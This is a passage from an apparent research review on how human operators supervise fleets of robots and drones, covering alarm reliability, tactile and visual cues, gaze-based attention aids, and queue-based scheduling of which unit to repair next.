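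Every participant had touch signals in both sessions, so the experiment can't show whether touch was better than no signal. Participants could also correct a course deviation with a single click, which gave them little to become absorbed in, and a person doing something more absorbing, such as backing a vehicle out of a tight space, might respond very differently.

The evidence is mixed on whether touch works better than sound. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* describes one experiment in which people perceived touch cues faster and more accurately than sounds, and another that found no difference in response time. It also describes a belt with eight vibrating motors that pointed a tank gunner toward a target. A similar belt could indicate which unit needs help. The designers used only eight motors because earlier research had found that adding more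 made their positions harder to tell apart, so a fleet of twenty would need a different way to identify each unit.

### A vest that made people feel more aware

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* seems to offer stronger support for touch, but its 18 participants weren't supervising a fleet. They watched one simulated car or drone at a time while up to three others converged on it. They felt more aware of hazards with a vest that vibrated to indicate the others' directions than with camera views alone.

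The researchers measured awareness with a questionnaire after each trial. For the drone, the average score rose from 16.0 with cameras alone to 21.5 with the vest, whether or not the cameras were on. For the car, it rose from 21.3 with cameras alone to 23.7 with the vest alone and 25.5 with both. Participants also reported how many vehicles were approaching, from where and in what order, but the results don't include how accurate these reports were.

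People whose screens were off therefore rated their awareness higher than people with four camera views. They may have known more about the hazards, or a few simple vibrations may just have made them feel more confident. The paper cites an earlier comparison in which scores on this questionnaire were more closely related to confidence than to accurate knowledge.

A one-second sound also signaled the hazard in every trial, with or without the vest. The vest never had to draw anyone away from other work, so the study provides no direct evidence on whether touch can break a fixation.

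### False alarms and misses

An alarm's designer has to choose how much evidence of a fault should trigger it. A sensitive alarm catches more faults but also goes off more often when there is no fault. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007), designers typically choose a sensitive setting because they assume that a missed fault is worse than a false alarm.

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance with an alarm, which means responding when it sounds, from reliance on it, which means assuming all is well when it's silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance.

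Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* with 39 student pilots, although the statistical tests are consistent with only 30 to 33. Each pilot flew one simulated drone, inspected targets through its camera and watched for ten faults on a set of gauges. One group had no alarms, another had perfect ones, and the other two had alarms that were 60% reliable. One of the unreliable alarms gave three false alarms and missed one fault, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three faults.

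Every group detected every fault in routine flight. The last column of the table gives results from routine flight, and the other results are from when pilots were inspecting a target.

| Alarm | Faults detected | Time to respond | Time to first look at gauges | Share of gaze on gauges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 19 s | 13% |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s | 4.5 s | 6% |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 16 s | 11% |
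| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 4 s | 19% |

Pilots who had experienced false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, and they seem to have spent about seven more seconds checking that the fault was real. Pilots with perfect alarms took 4.5 seconds to look. These times may not all cover the same events, because the pilots without alarms apparently responded before they looked at the gauges.

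When the miss-prone alarm sounded, pilots looked within four seconds, but they also checked the gauges while it was silent. They spent 19% of their time looking at the gauges, more than pilots who had no alarm, and seemed to find fewer of the camouflaged targets in the camera picture. Their 58% fault detection rate includes faults that never triggered an alarm, so it partly reflects the alarm's failures rather than the pilots' responses.

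Ignoring an alarm can be sensible if it's usually wrong. Suppose that a share *P* of alarms are genuine, a glance at the alarming unit costs *g* seconds and the current repair needs *R* more seconds. If delay is equally harmful everywhere, looking now is worthwhile when

*PR* > *g*.

If a glance takes four seconds and the current repair has a minute left, the operator should look even if only one alarm in fifteen is genuine. In the group whose alarm system erred mostly by giving false alarms, between two-thirds and three-quarters of alarms were genuine. A 16-second delay is hard to justify at that rate, although the pilots didn't know the exact figures, and looking away from a magnified target may have set them back more than a glance usually would.

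### Unreliable alarms with several drones

Levinthal and Wickens ran a similar test in 2006 with two or four drones, using software that pointed out possible targets. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the software was 90% reliable in one version and 60% reliable in two others. One of the 60% versions had three times as many misses as false alarms, and the other had three times as many false alarms as misses. People responded more slowly with the version prone to false alarms than with either of the others. This extends the single-drone result to a small fleet, but the task was finding targets, not leaving a half-finished repair.

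A larger fleet may also reduce trust in imperfect software. In an experiment by Ruff and colleagues, people rated their trust in a 95% reliable decision aid lower as their fleet grew from one drone to two and then four.

False alarms don't always do more harm than misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* found that a setting with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task. Chen and Terrence found that false alarms did more harm to people who rated themselves good at controlling their attention, while misses did more harm to those who didn't. Lees and Lee found that alarms people could understand but didn't need to act on increased trust. An example in a delivery fleet might be an alarm for a vehicle whose path clears before the operator looks.

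Wickens and Dixon combined earlier studies and estimated that an alarm less than about 70% reliable is worse than none. The alarms in these experiments were only 60% reliable, so the results probably overstate the harm from a well-designed system. But reliability can mislead when faults are rare. Suppose software catches 99% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy vehicles each time it checks them. If one check in a thousand coincides with a fault, the software is right 99% of the time, but only 9% of its alarms are genuine.

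That software would give a false alarm about every 12 minutes in a fleet of eight and every five minutes in a fleet of twenty. The share of genuine alarms stays the same, but operators of the larger fleet are interrupted more often and have more chances to learn to ignore the alarms. These rates are only calculations, and the experiments with two and four drones don't show how quickly people supervising twenty would stop responding.

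### Do people fail to hear alarms?

The 2005 experiment provides the clearest evidence on whether demanding visual work keeps people from noticing alarms. Pilots with perfect alarms missed no faults while inspecting targets, but pilots whose alarms were prone to sounding falsely missed 58% of the faults, even though the alarms announced nearly all of them. If visual load alone had kept pilots from noticing the alarms, the group with perfect alarms should have missed many faults too, so distrust better explains most of the misses.

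The miss rate of zero is uncertain because each group had only about eight pilots. If half of the ten faults occurred during inspections, the group with perfect alarms had roughly 40 chances to miss one. Zero misses in 40 chances is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. The pilots also knew that faults were coming, unlike an operator who hasn't heard an alarm for weeks.

In the Illinois studies, sound alarms seemed to do little during inspections in the 2002 experiment but worked well in Wickens and colleagues' two-drone study. None of these experiments directly measured whether pilots heard the alarms. If an eye tracker records a quick glance toward the gauges, that is good evidence the pilot heard the alarm, even if the pilot then does nothing. If there is no glance, the pilot may not have heard the alarm or may have heard it and decided to carry on.

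Time on task may also affect whether operators notice alarms. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, cites a drone study in which people detected fewer threat warnings as a 32-minute task went on. Fatigue or declining vigilance could cause this without any fixation.

### Fault indicators in place of a checklist

The largest improvement came from an experiment in which operators started without automatic warnings. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), five experienced military operators monitored the health of five simulated drones. They checked each drone's 13 readings against a paper checklist, one drone at a time. Each drone took five minutes, so a full round took about 25. Operators needed an average of 13 minutes to find the source of a fault and three minutes to notice that a drone had left its route.

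The researchers then added indicators that marked each reading as normal, slightly out of range (orange) or faulty (red), and showed all the drones on the screen at once. Operators now detected faults in five seconds on average, with either five or ten drones. Checking one drone still took two minutes, so they must have been responding to the indicators rather than finding the faults on their regular rounds.

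With an earlier version of the interface, which used four indicators per drone, operators reported high workload and a feeling of losing control when the 17th drone was added. A later version showed a single status icon for each drone on the map, and a new alert for drones leaving their route cut the time to detect that problem from three minutes to five seconds. Operators managed to supervise 15 to 17 drones with this version. Porat and colleagues concluded that one experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15.

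This is unusually direct evidence about larger fleets, but the operators were only monitoring health readings. In the group's next study, seven of the ten operators gave up before the end when they had to guard a building, follow a vehicle and scan a shoreline with three drones. In another study, some operators neglected at least one of their four video feeds.

The experiment also can't isolate the benefit of the two-stage indicators, because the researchers introduced them together with the shared screen and didn't compare them with a single red light. The same five people tested every version, at least a month apart, so practice may have helped, but practice alone is unlikely to explain a drop from minutes to seconds.

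Operators were still slow to find the cause of a fault until the researchers added graphs of how each reading had changed over time. They could then find it in under five minutes in 95% of cases. But they could supervise at most ten drones, because diagnosis took more of their attention and they didn't have time to examine every fault. A tool that makes each repair easier can evidently leave less attention for the rest of the fleet if it leads operators to attempt repairs they would otherwise have abandoned.

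Detecting a problem in five seconds helps only if the operator is willing to leave the current job. In the invented fleet, an alarm could have alerted the operator as soon as vehicle 7 stopped, but if the operator had still freed vehicle 3 first, vehicle 7 would have blocked the driveway for the same four minutes.

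## Does changing the display or tracking the operator's gaze work better than an alarm?

An alarm is one more thing to see or hear, so an operator absorbed in one unit may miss it too. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) called it a paradox that designers try to cure tunneling with the very warnings that tunneling makes people neglect. They drew on a theory that divides a shift of attention into three steps: disengaging from one thing, moving to another and engaging with it. An alarm gives the operator something to move to but may not cause the first step, so the researchers tried briefly removing what the operator was looking at.

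### Taking the picture away

The 23 participants worked at French aerospace institutes. Each supervised one real ground robot from a room where they couldn't see it. The robot drove itself to a search area, and the operator then steered it by joystick to read short messages on both sides of a metal target. During the reading task, an experimenter sent a low-battery signal that made the robot head home by itself. The battery icon turned orange, a message appeared below it, the word "Supervised" flashed twice, and the mission status changed to "Back to base". Everyone had practiced this situation and knew to let the robot return.

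Of the 12 people who had no further help, 8 kept trying to read the target. The robot's behavior surprised them, and they said afterward that they had noticed none of the changes on the screen. The other 4 noticed quickly and let the robot return.

For the remaining 11 people, the video vanished when the battery signal arrived. After one second, an explanation appeared in its place for three seconds, and then the video returned with the explanation on top for three more. The robot stood still throughout. All 11 noticed the failure, and 10 let the robot return. The other knowingly continued for 50 seconds, believing the battery would last. In an earlier flight-simulator test of the same idea, 2 of 13 pilots continued a landing they knew was dangerous. Removing the video can make people aware of a problem, but they may still decide to continue.

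If the treatment had no effect, a gap as large as 8 of 12 versus 1 of 11 would occur only about 1% of the time. The sample is still tiny, and each person encountered the failure only once. All 11 noticed it, which is consistent with a true noticing rate as low as about 76%. Begault and colleagues point out that experimenters can usually introduce an unexpected failure only once per block of trials, which makes it hard to collect more data.

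After the failure, people without help spent 91% of their time looking at the video, compared with 60% for those with help. But people who had agreed to abandon the target no longer needed to see it, so that decision could explain their wider gaze. Their reaction to the one-second blank is better evidence, since nine of the 11 looked elsewhere before it ended, five of them at the battery gauge.

The treatment combined a blank picture, an explanation in the middle of the screen and a stationary robot. This combination worked much better than small changes around the edge of the screen. But Dehais and colleagues had no group that saw the explanation without losing the video, and none that heard a sound, so the experiment doesn't show that removing the video works better than a good alarm.

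The system also didn't detect tunneling. The experimenters triggered it along with a planned fault, whether or not the operator was fixated, and a third of the people without help had noticed the fault anyway. The explanation concerned the robot the operator was already driving. In the invented fleet, a message about vehicle 7 would replace vehicle 3's picture, and the operator would then have to decide which vehicle mattered more.

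### Tinting the screen and pointing to the alert

Removing information from a display can harm the main task. Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020), in *Red Alert*, describe an earlier air-traffic-control display that removed information to draw attention to alerts. People responded to the alerts much sooner, but they took longer to resume their work and did it less well. Simple color changes, by contrast, may attract too little attention. Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014), in *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, compared five designs and found that color, even when animated, caught attention less well than movement. A marker that turns from green to amber, like vehicle 7's, is therefore a weak signal.

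Saint-Lot and colleagues tested a compromise. When two aircraft came too close, the standard display flashed a red "ALRT" on the aircraft's label. Theirs also tinted the whole screen orange-red for 0.3 seconds, faintly enough that everything stayed readable. Twenty-two experienced controllers each worked two busy 15-minute scenarios, one with the tint and one without. Nobody told them what the tint meant.

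They detected 69.4% of alerts with the tint and 57.9% without it, a gain of about 0.7 alerts out of six. Their average response time fell from 9.7 to 6.4 seconds, and their performance on the main task did not drop significantly. Unlike the robot experiment, this one compared the new display with a warning that controllers actually use, though that warning was silent.

Half of the controllers worked out what the tint was for. The others thought that the software or screen had failed, or that the experimenters were trying to distract them. With the tint, those who understood it detected 91.7% of alerts, compared with 47.0% for those who didn't. Saint-Lot and colleagues concluded that controllers would need training. Explaining the tint would be easy, but training may not raise detection to 91.7%. Controllers who happened to spot an alert just after a flash had a better chance of guessing what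 the tint was for, so detecting alerts may have led some of them to understand it. The controllers who understood the tint also responded faster overall, and the tint did not speed up one group significantly more than the other.

A full-screen tint also doesn't show where to look. Peillard, Cunin and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Improving Attention Redirection in Complex Systems Using Augmented Reality*, tested cues that do. Eighteen people wore a headset that drew graphics over their view of a large touchscreen. Ten simulated drones moved around the middle of the screen, and whenever one stopped, the participant had to align a slider within 15 seconds. Meanwhile, faint halos appeared in the corners, and the participant had five seconds to touch each one. The headset displayed nothing, a small map that marked the corner with the halo, or a red line pointing to that corner.

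People missed 28.1% of the corner alerts with no cue, 12.0% with the map and 9.8% with the line. They missed about the same number of drone tasks in all three conditions. They responded slightly faster with the line than with the map (2.5 seconds against 2.7), but the difference in missed alerts between the two was not significant.

The benefit is clear, but there may have been little tunneling to reduce. Each ten-minute session had about 100 corner alerts, or one every six seconds, and everyone expected them. Participants were constantly switching between short jobs, and the experiment didn't include eye tracking. A faint halo is also a poor alarm, and a beep might have produced much of the same improvement.

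Peillard and colleagues also describe a 2016 experiment by Prinet in which people did four tasks at once on a simulator. A blinking red outline, meant to warn them that they were spending too long on a task, didn't help and made their performance on some tasks worse. A green outline around the task they should do next improved some of their work. Neither outline helped them notice alarms at the edge of the screen. An operator fixated on one vehicle may therefore benefit more from a cue that points to the next vehicle needing attention than from a warning about fixation.

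### Inferring fixation from eye movements

In these three experiments, the trigger was a fault or alert, not the operator's state. An eye tracker, a camera-based device that estimates where on the screen a person is looking, could help detect fixation itself. Software divides the screen into areas, perhaps one for each unit, and records how long the operator looks at each and how often their gaze moves between them. It could then flag an operator who has looked at one unit for a long time or has stopped looking at the others.

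Gaze can't show when a long look becomes tunneling, because it doesn't show the consequences of neglecting the other units. Dehais and colleagues considered eye movements a reliable sign of narrowed attention, but in their experiment both groups spent more and more time on the video before anything went wrong, as they moved from watching the robot drive to inspecting the target. A simple limit on viewing time could have interrupted people who were doing what the task required.

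More elaborate measures still face this problem. *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* notes that the percentage of time spent looking at an area leaves out how the gaze moves between areas. Transition entropy measures how unpredictable those movements are:

*H* = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* Σⱼ *pᵢⱼ* log₂ *pᵢⱼ*.

Here *pᵢ* is the share of looks that fall on unit *i*, and *pᵢⱼ* is the chance that the next look after unit *i* goes to unit *j*. An operator with eight vehicles who picks each next vehicle at random from the other seven scores log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. One who only alternates between vehicles 3 and 4 scores zero, because each next look is certain. An operator who checks all eight in a fixed order also scores zero, so a low score could mean either fixation or a disciplined routine. To tell them apart, the software also has to check which vehicles the operator looks at.

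Gaze also doesn't always show what an operator is attending to. *Human Strategies for Multitasking, Search, and Control Improved via Real-Time Memory Aid* (2015) treats even brief looks as usually informative, but acknowledges that people sometimes look at something without seeing it. In the process-control experiments, people looked at a second fault and still left it waiting. An operator can also notice a flashing marker from the corner of an eye without turning to it.

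People also differ in what draws their gaze, which makes it hard to set one threshold for everyone. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) built a tool that records an operator's gaze and replays some of the shifts so that the operator can explain them. Twelve novices each watched eight minutes of recorded video from two household robots, with three camera views per robot. The researchers calculated how often each kind of robot activity drew a participant's gaze away from the other robot, relative to how much of the time that activity was happening.

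Zhou and colleagues measured how well people's rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Agreement was 0.24 for actions such as grabbing or opening something, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.17 between two people's rankings. For lower-level movements, such as extending an arm, it was 0.14. Agreement on actions was higher, 0.54 to 0.70, among people who watched the same type of scene. Because participants saw different videos and had to talk to the robots while watching, they caution against treating the differences between people as stable personal traits.

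Participants generally looked at precise gripper work more often than its frequency would predict, and at driving and idling less often. This is a bad sign for fleets because a stuck vehicle is often idle. One participant described being bored while a robot was stuck and becoming interested again when it seemed to find something.

The explanations are less reliable than the gaze records. One participant couldn't tell whether the replay restored a memory or created a false one. Zhou and colleagues also warn that employers could use such records for surveillance. They haven't yet tested whether adjusting a display to an operator's habits reduces neglect.

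### Cues for five to ten units

Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory found a way to use gaze without deciding whether the operator is fixated. *Single operator, multiple robots* (Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton, 2010) presented a model of situation awareness based on eye movements. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapted the ideas behind fan-out into a model that predicts supervision failures as they develop.

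Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, explain how it works. The operator supervises five simulated drones that fly in straight lines toward targets, on a map with 18 hazard areas. One of the hazards jumps to a new position every four seconds, so a safe route can suddenly become dangerous. Twice a second, the model estimates the chance that a drone will be damaged from three things:

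- how long the operator took to look at the drone or hazard involved;
- how many times the operator's gaze has rested on irrelevant objects;
- how much time there is between the drone's route first crossing the hazard and the drone reaching it.

If the estimate is high enough, the hazard flashes blue. Gartenberg and colleagues report that this cue reduced errors by more than 50% in an earlier test. In a new experiment, 22 students made fewer errors when the correct hazard flashed than when a random one did. That comparison may exaggerate the cue's benefit, because a random flash can mislead people.

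In a comparison more relevant to alarms, the hazard flashed for some participants as soon as a drone's route crossed it, wherever they were looking. These participants made more memory and planning errors, such as seeing the danger, deciding to do something else first and not returning in time. Those whose cue depended on their gaze got it later and made more perception errors, because they didn't always see it in time to act. Waiting to find out whether operators will notice a hazard unaided uses up time they may need. A fleet display could give a discreet early cue, then a stronger one if the vehicle is still in danger.

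Part of the neglect in this simulation was unavoidable. When a drone reached its target, the operator searched a photograph for an object, and the map controls stopped working until the search was over, so even someone who saw the flash immediately couldn't always act on it. The researchers also had to discard data from 7 of the original 29 students because the eye tracker recorded poorly or not at all.

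In *EyeFrame*, Taylor and colleagues (2015) used a simpler rule that requires no knowledge of hazards. Forty-two people supervised 4 to 10 simulated firefighting robots, each on its own map. For one group, a red frame surrounded the map that the person had gone longest without looking at, and a paler frame surrounded the next most neglected. Looking at a framed map for about a third of a second removed its frame. Another group saw frames that moved at random and knew they were meaningless, and the rest saw no frames.

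The people with gaze-based frames scored much higher than both other groups, and their pupils were smaller, which suggests less mental effort. They also micromanaged less, more often sending a robot straight to a victim instead of guiding it through intermediate points. Compared with the group that had no frames, they micromanaged less by under 0.2 standard deviations with four to seven robots, but by 0.55 to 0.6 with eight to ten. These estimates are rough because each group had only about 14 people. Still, the study is some of the best evidence that tracking gaze can help when an operator supervises more than a handful of units.

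The game suited the rule unusually well. New victims kept appearing on every map, so the longer a person ignored a map, the more likely it was to need attention. Each intervention took only a click or two, so people had no long repairs to become absorbed in. In a delivery fleet, though, the most neglected vehicle may be parked safely while another blocks a road. It's also unclear how much the eye tracker contributed, because no group had frames that depended on the last click instead of the last look.

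The same question arises in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019). Thirty people supervised six simulated drones and checked photographs for targets before time ran out. An adaptive version of the control station recommended which drone to handle next, based partly on where the operator was looking. It also showed the time left for each drone and turned a drone's time bar and control panel red when five seconds or less remained.

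With the adaptive station, people completed 97.3% of their 170 tasks, compared with 95.4% at the ordinary station, and got 90.4% right, compared with 88.4%. Each gain is about three tasks per person. Only the recommendation used gaze, and participants rated its helpfulness 0.4 on average, where 0 meant irrelevant and 1 meant a little helpful. They gave 1.27 to the color change on the control panel, which needs only a clock, so the small improvement is weak evidence that gaze tracking helps. Practice may also have contributed, because Lim and colleagues list the ordinary station first in their procedure but elsewhere describe the order as random. A typical task took about three seconds, which left little opportunity for a long fixation.

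### Interrupting during a real emergency

An operator handling a real emergency may look exactly like one who is tunneling, with eyes fixed on one picture and a racing heart. Dehais and colleagues warned that heart rate changes with emotion and varies widely between people, so it's a poor basis for deciding when to intervene.

An unnecessary interruption usually causes only a short delay. Altmann and Trafton found in *Task Interruption* that people took 3.8 seconds to restart a complex task after an interruption, compared with 1.9 seconds between uninterrupted actions. Trafton, Altmann and Brock found in *Huh, what was I doing?* that a red arrow marking a person's last action helped them resume faster. A fleet display could also mark the last maneuver the operator tried with vehicle 3.

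Removing the picture at the wrong moment could do far more harm. In the ground-robot experiment, the video was gone for four seconds in all, long enough for a vehicle backing up at walking pace to travel more than five meters. The experimenters avoided this danger by stopping the robot, but a vehicle on a railway crossing should not stop.

As with unreliable alarms, a quick glance can be worthwhile even when most warnings are wrong, but blanking the screen requires much more certainty. Suppose that it prevents harm *B* when the operator needs the interruption and causes harm *C* otherwise. If *p* is the chance that the operator needs it, blanking the screen is worthwhile only when

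*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If a needed interruption saves the equivalent of 60 seconds of delay and a needless one carries a collision risk equivalent to 600 seconds, interrupting is worthwhile only if the chance that it is needed exceeds 91%. Dehais and colleagues therefore recommended removing information from the display only as a last resort, in highly hazardous situations where ordinary alerts have failed.

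Frequent mistakes would also make operators' work harder. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports a survey of 26 air traffic controllers who had experienced false conflict alerts. Of these, 73% said the alerts increased their workload and 38% said the alerts reduced their situation awareness. False alerts that also hid the traffic would probably be worse than these ordinary warnings. Saint-Lot and colleagues were also concerned that controllers might get used to the red tint if it appeared often.

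Gaze tracking could show which alerts the operator has already looked at. When vehicle 7 reports that it has stopped, the system could begin with a pointer to it and make the pointer more prominent only if the operator doesn't look. If the operator looks and then returns to vehicle 3, the system should treat this as a possibly deliberate choice. It could ask for a one-click acknowledgment, which would help distinguish an operator who has postponed dealing with vehicle 7 from one who looked at it without taking in the problem.

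## Does it help to have software choose which unit comes next?

However prominent an alert about one unit is, the operator still has to decide when to act on it. Software can take over part of that decision by ranking the units that need help and either recommending one or presenting only that one. Researchers who build such systems use queueing theory, which has good rules for choosing the next job, but people work less efficiently under those rules than the theory assumes.

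### The operator as a server

Queueing theory describes systems in which jobs arrive at unpredictable times and wait for a server. In a fleet, the operator is the server and each unit that needs help is a job. The rule for picking the next job is called the queue discipline. The operator goes to the unit that has waited longest under "first come, first served", and to the one with the quickest repair under "shortest job first".

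Suppose three vehicles stop at the same moment and need repairs of 20, 60 and 100 seconds. If the operator does the shortest repair first and the longest last, the vehicles are moving again after 20, 80 and 180 seconds, an average of 93 seconds. In the reverse order, the times are 100, 160 and 180 seconds, an average of 147. The repairs take three minutes in total either way, but starting with the longest makes the other two vehicles wait longer.

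A similar rule works when some delays matter more than others. Let the repair of unit *i* take *dᵢ* seconds, and let each second of delay to that unit cost *wᵢ*. Putting unit *i* just ahead of unit *j* costs *wⱼdᵢ* in extra delay to *j*, and the reverse order costs *wᵢdⱼ*. Unit *i* should therefore go first if

*wᵢ*/*dᵢ* > *wⱼ*/*dⱼ*.

If delay is equally harmful for every vehicle, this rule is shortest job first. If delay to the 100-second vehicle is ten times as harmful as delay to the others, its ratio is 10/100, which is higher than 1/20, so it goes first.

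Both rules assume that harm builds up steadily. Suppose instead that the 100-second vehicle will crash 120 seconds after it stops. Under shortest job first, the operator starts on it after 80 seconds, which leaves only 40 seconds for a 100-second repair, and the vehicle crashes. If the operator starts with it and then takes the other two in order of length, the three vehicles are moving after 100, 120 and 180 seconds. The average rises from 93 to 133 seconds, but that delay is minor compared with a crash.

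The software also needs accurate estimates of how long each repair will take. If the job estimated at 20 seconds takes 200 and the operator finishes it, the three vehicles wait an average of 273 seconds. With the right estimate, the average would have been 193. If quick jobs keep arriving, a unit with a long repair may never reach the front of the queue.

In their basic form, these rules apply only when the operator has finished a job, so none of them would have moved the operator off vehicle 3 during its six-minute repair. Most of the software tested so far addresses only the choice of the next unit, not the separate problem of getting the operator to leave the current one.

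There is also nothing to choose unless at least two units are waiting. If each vehicle breaks down once an hour on average and none is waiting when a six-minute repair begins, the chance that two or more are waiting when it ends is about 14% in a fleet of eight and 55% in a fleet of twenty. Good scheduling should therefore matter more in larger fleets. This prediction comes from queueing arithmetic, and the experiments that forced people to follow a queue used only six or eight robots.

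### Open and forced queues

*Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, describes two experiments on whether software can direct a person to a particular robot without making the person less effective. Participants supervised simulated robots exploring an office building. Their main task was to spot victims in the robots' camera pictures and mark them on a map. They also had to rescue failed robots by driving each one to its next waypoint.

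With the open queue, a panel showed a tile for every robot, green if it was working and yellow if it had a problem, and the operator could go to any of them. With the forced queue, the panel showed one failed robot at a time. The next alarm appeared only after the operator had fixed that robot or given up on it for the rest of the session by pressing a button marked "Dead".

The first experiment used six robots. Thirty people provided usable data, each in three 15-minute sessions: one with the open queue, one with a first-come-first-served queue and one with no alarms. All the repairs were equally difficult, so their order shouldn't have mattered. The researchers therefore expected the two queues to do equally well if directing people's attention didn't hurt performance.

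| Experiment I | Open queue | First come, first served | No alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total fault detection time | 933 s | 1,120 s | 1,210 s |
| Total delay in selecting robots that had a victim in view | 1,303 s | 1,548 s | 1,559 s |
| Neglect time | 1,741 s | 1,887 s | 1,629 s |
| Time from selecting such a robot to marking the victim | 17.6 s | 16.0 s | 14.9 s |

Fault detection time was the time from a robot's failure until the operator selected that robot. The open queue cut total detection time by 23% compared with no alarms, which was the only significant difference on this measure. The forced queue cut it by just 7%. Some of the delay with the forced queue came from its design, which hid a second robot's alarm until the operator had dealt with the first. Operators who relied on this display had to handle faults one at a time, as in cognitive lockup.

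Neglect time was longest with the forced queue, and significantly longer than with no alarms. This may not mean that the forced queue made neglect worse, because the figure is hard to interpret. It exceeds the 900 seconds of a session, so it must add several robots together. It must also exclude much of the time that robots spent alone, because an operator who can select only one of six robots at a time leaves the other five alone for at least 4,500 seconds in total. A long neglect time isn't necessarily harmful either. Operators without alarms may have had shorter neglect times because they had to keep checking healthy robots to find the broken ones.

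Lewis and colleagues treat the time to mark a victim, in the last row of the table, as a sign of situation awareness, since the operator has to work out where the robot is and which way its camera points. They report in the text that marking took longest with the open queue, and significantly longer than with no alarms. Their summary table instead shows the open queue as faster than no alarms. The figures in the text support only the first version, so Experiment I doesn't support the claim that the open queue improved awareness.

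### Shortest job first with eight robots

In Experiment II, the repairs differed in length, so software had a better chance to help. A robot could be stuck, its camera picture could freeze, its controls could lag by two or three seconds, or its position on the map could stop updating. In a pretest with ten people, map failures took longest to repair, while stuck robots and frozen cameras were quickest. Thirty new participants then supervised eight robots with the open queue, a shortest-first queue and a first-come-first-served queue.

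| Experiment II | Open queue | Shortest first | First come, first served |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False victim marks | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 389 s | 478 s | 583 s |
| Distance the robots traveled | 321 m | 310 m | 293 m |

Shortest-first, the theoretically best order, did no better than an open queue that let operators choose. Operators with the open queue resolved significantly more failures than those with first come, first served. Shortest-first came between the two, and its advantage over first come, first served just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). Neglect time and fault detection time did not differ significantly between the three displays, so the experiment gives no good evidence that either forced queue increased or reduced neglect.

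The order reversed for missed victims. Operators with the open queue missed the most, and all the differences between displays were significant. Lewis and colleagues suggest that choosing among failed robots used attention that the search needed. Part of the gap could also come from how far the robots traveled. They went slightly farther with the open queue, though not significantly so, and covering more ground brings more victims into view that the operator can miss. Operators found about the same number of victims with every display.

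Operators also found the open queue the most frustrating, perhaps because seeing every unfinished job at once is stressful. This is surprising, since one might expect people to be more annoyed by being told what to do.

When Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) first reported Experiment II in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, they concluded that software could schedule operators' attention effectively, since the shortest-first queue was never the worst on any measure. The later account, which covers both experiments, concludes that the results did not confirm the idea. Both conclusions are defensible, because shortest-first gave a balanced performance but not the expected improvement over the open queue.

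### Loss of choice, or a conflict of plans?

Lewis and colleagues offer two explanations for the disappointing results. One is that people switch less efficiently when they haven't chosen the switch themselves. An operator who picks the next robot already has some idea of where it is and what is wrong with it, while one who is sent to it has to find out. The other is that the queue conflicted with what operators wanted to do next, so they used it less.

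A reanalysis, *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, tested one version of the first explanation, the idea that operators who choose for themselves move to a nearby robot, which shares landmarks with the last one, while a forced queue sends them across the building. It measured the straight-line distance between each robot an operator selected and the one before it. In Experiment I, the average was 23.1 with the open queue and 22.7 with first come, first served. In Experiment II, the averages were 42.6 for the open queue, 43.0 for shortest-first and 45.4 for first come, first served. None of these differences was significant.

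Long jumps therefore don't seem to be the cause. But the analysis included every switch, even those that operators made to mark victims, which could have hidden a modest difference in the queue-directed switches. Losing the choice could also hurt performance even when the next robot is close by. The researchers called the source of the problem unresolved.

*Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) supports the second explanation. The study assigned 48 people to either an open queue or a forced, shortest-first queue, with six robots. The system reported 90% of failures to half of each group and only 50% to the other half. At both levels of reliability, people with the forced queue seldom used it to select robots, and picked them from the camera pictures instead. People with the open queue used it heavily, but turned to the cameras more when it missed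 half the failures.

This could mean that operators had their own plans and worked around the queue. But a panel with one tile also has less to click on than a panel with six, and finding victims, the main task, naturally starts with the cameras. The clicks don't show whether anyone rejected the queue's choice because they preferred another robot.

Operators with the more reliable open queue repaired more robots than those with the less reliable version, but they marked a smaller share of the victims who appeared on camera. Both differences fell just short of significance. Chien and colleagues suggest that the constant stream of requests drew attention away from the search. If so, a list of every fault can draw people into repair work and away from the job they were told to put first. The study measured repairs, victims, distance and workload, but not how long one robot waited while the operator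 worked on another.

A cleaner test of the effect of losing the choice would pair participants. The first member of each pair would choose freely which robot to visit next, and the second would have to visit robots in the same order. If the second were slower, a bad order couldn't be the reason.

### A calculated schedule that should have worked

The shortest-job-first rule ignores the details of a mission. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) tried to calculate the best order for a particular mission. They used the eight-minute maze game from the earlier research on fan-out. Operators gain a point for each object they collect and lose one for each robot lost, and they must find a city on a map for each pickup.

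Their model has four parts:

- how a robot's state changes while the operator works with it;
- how it changes while the operator leaves it alone;
- how long the operator takes to pick the next robot;
- which robot the operator picks.

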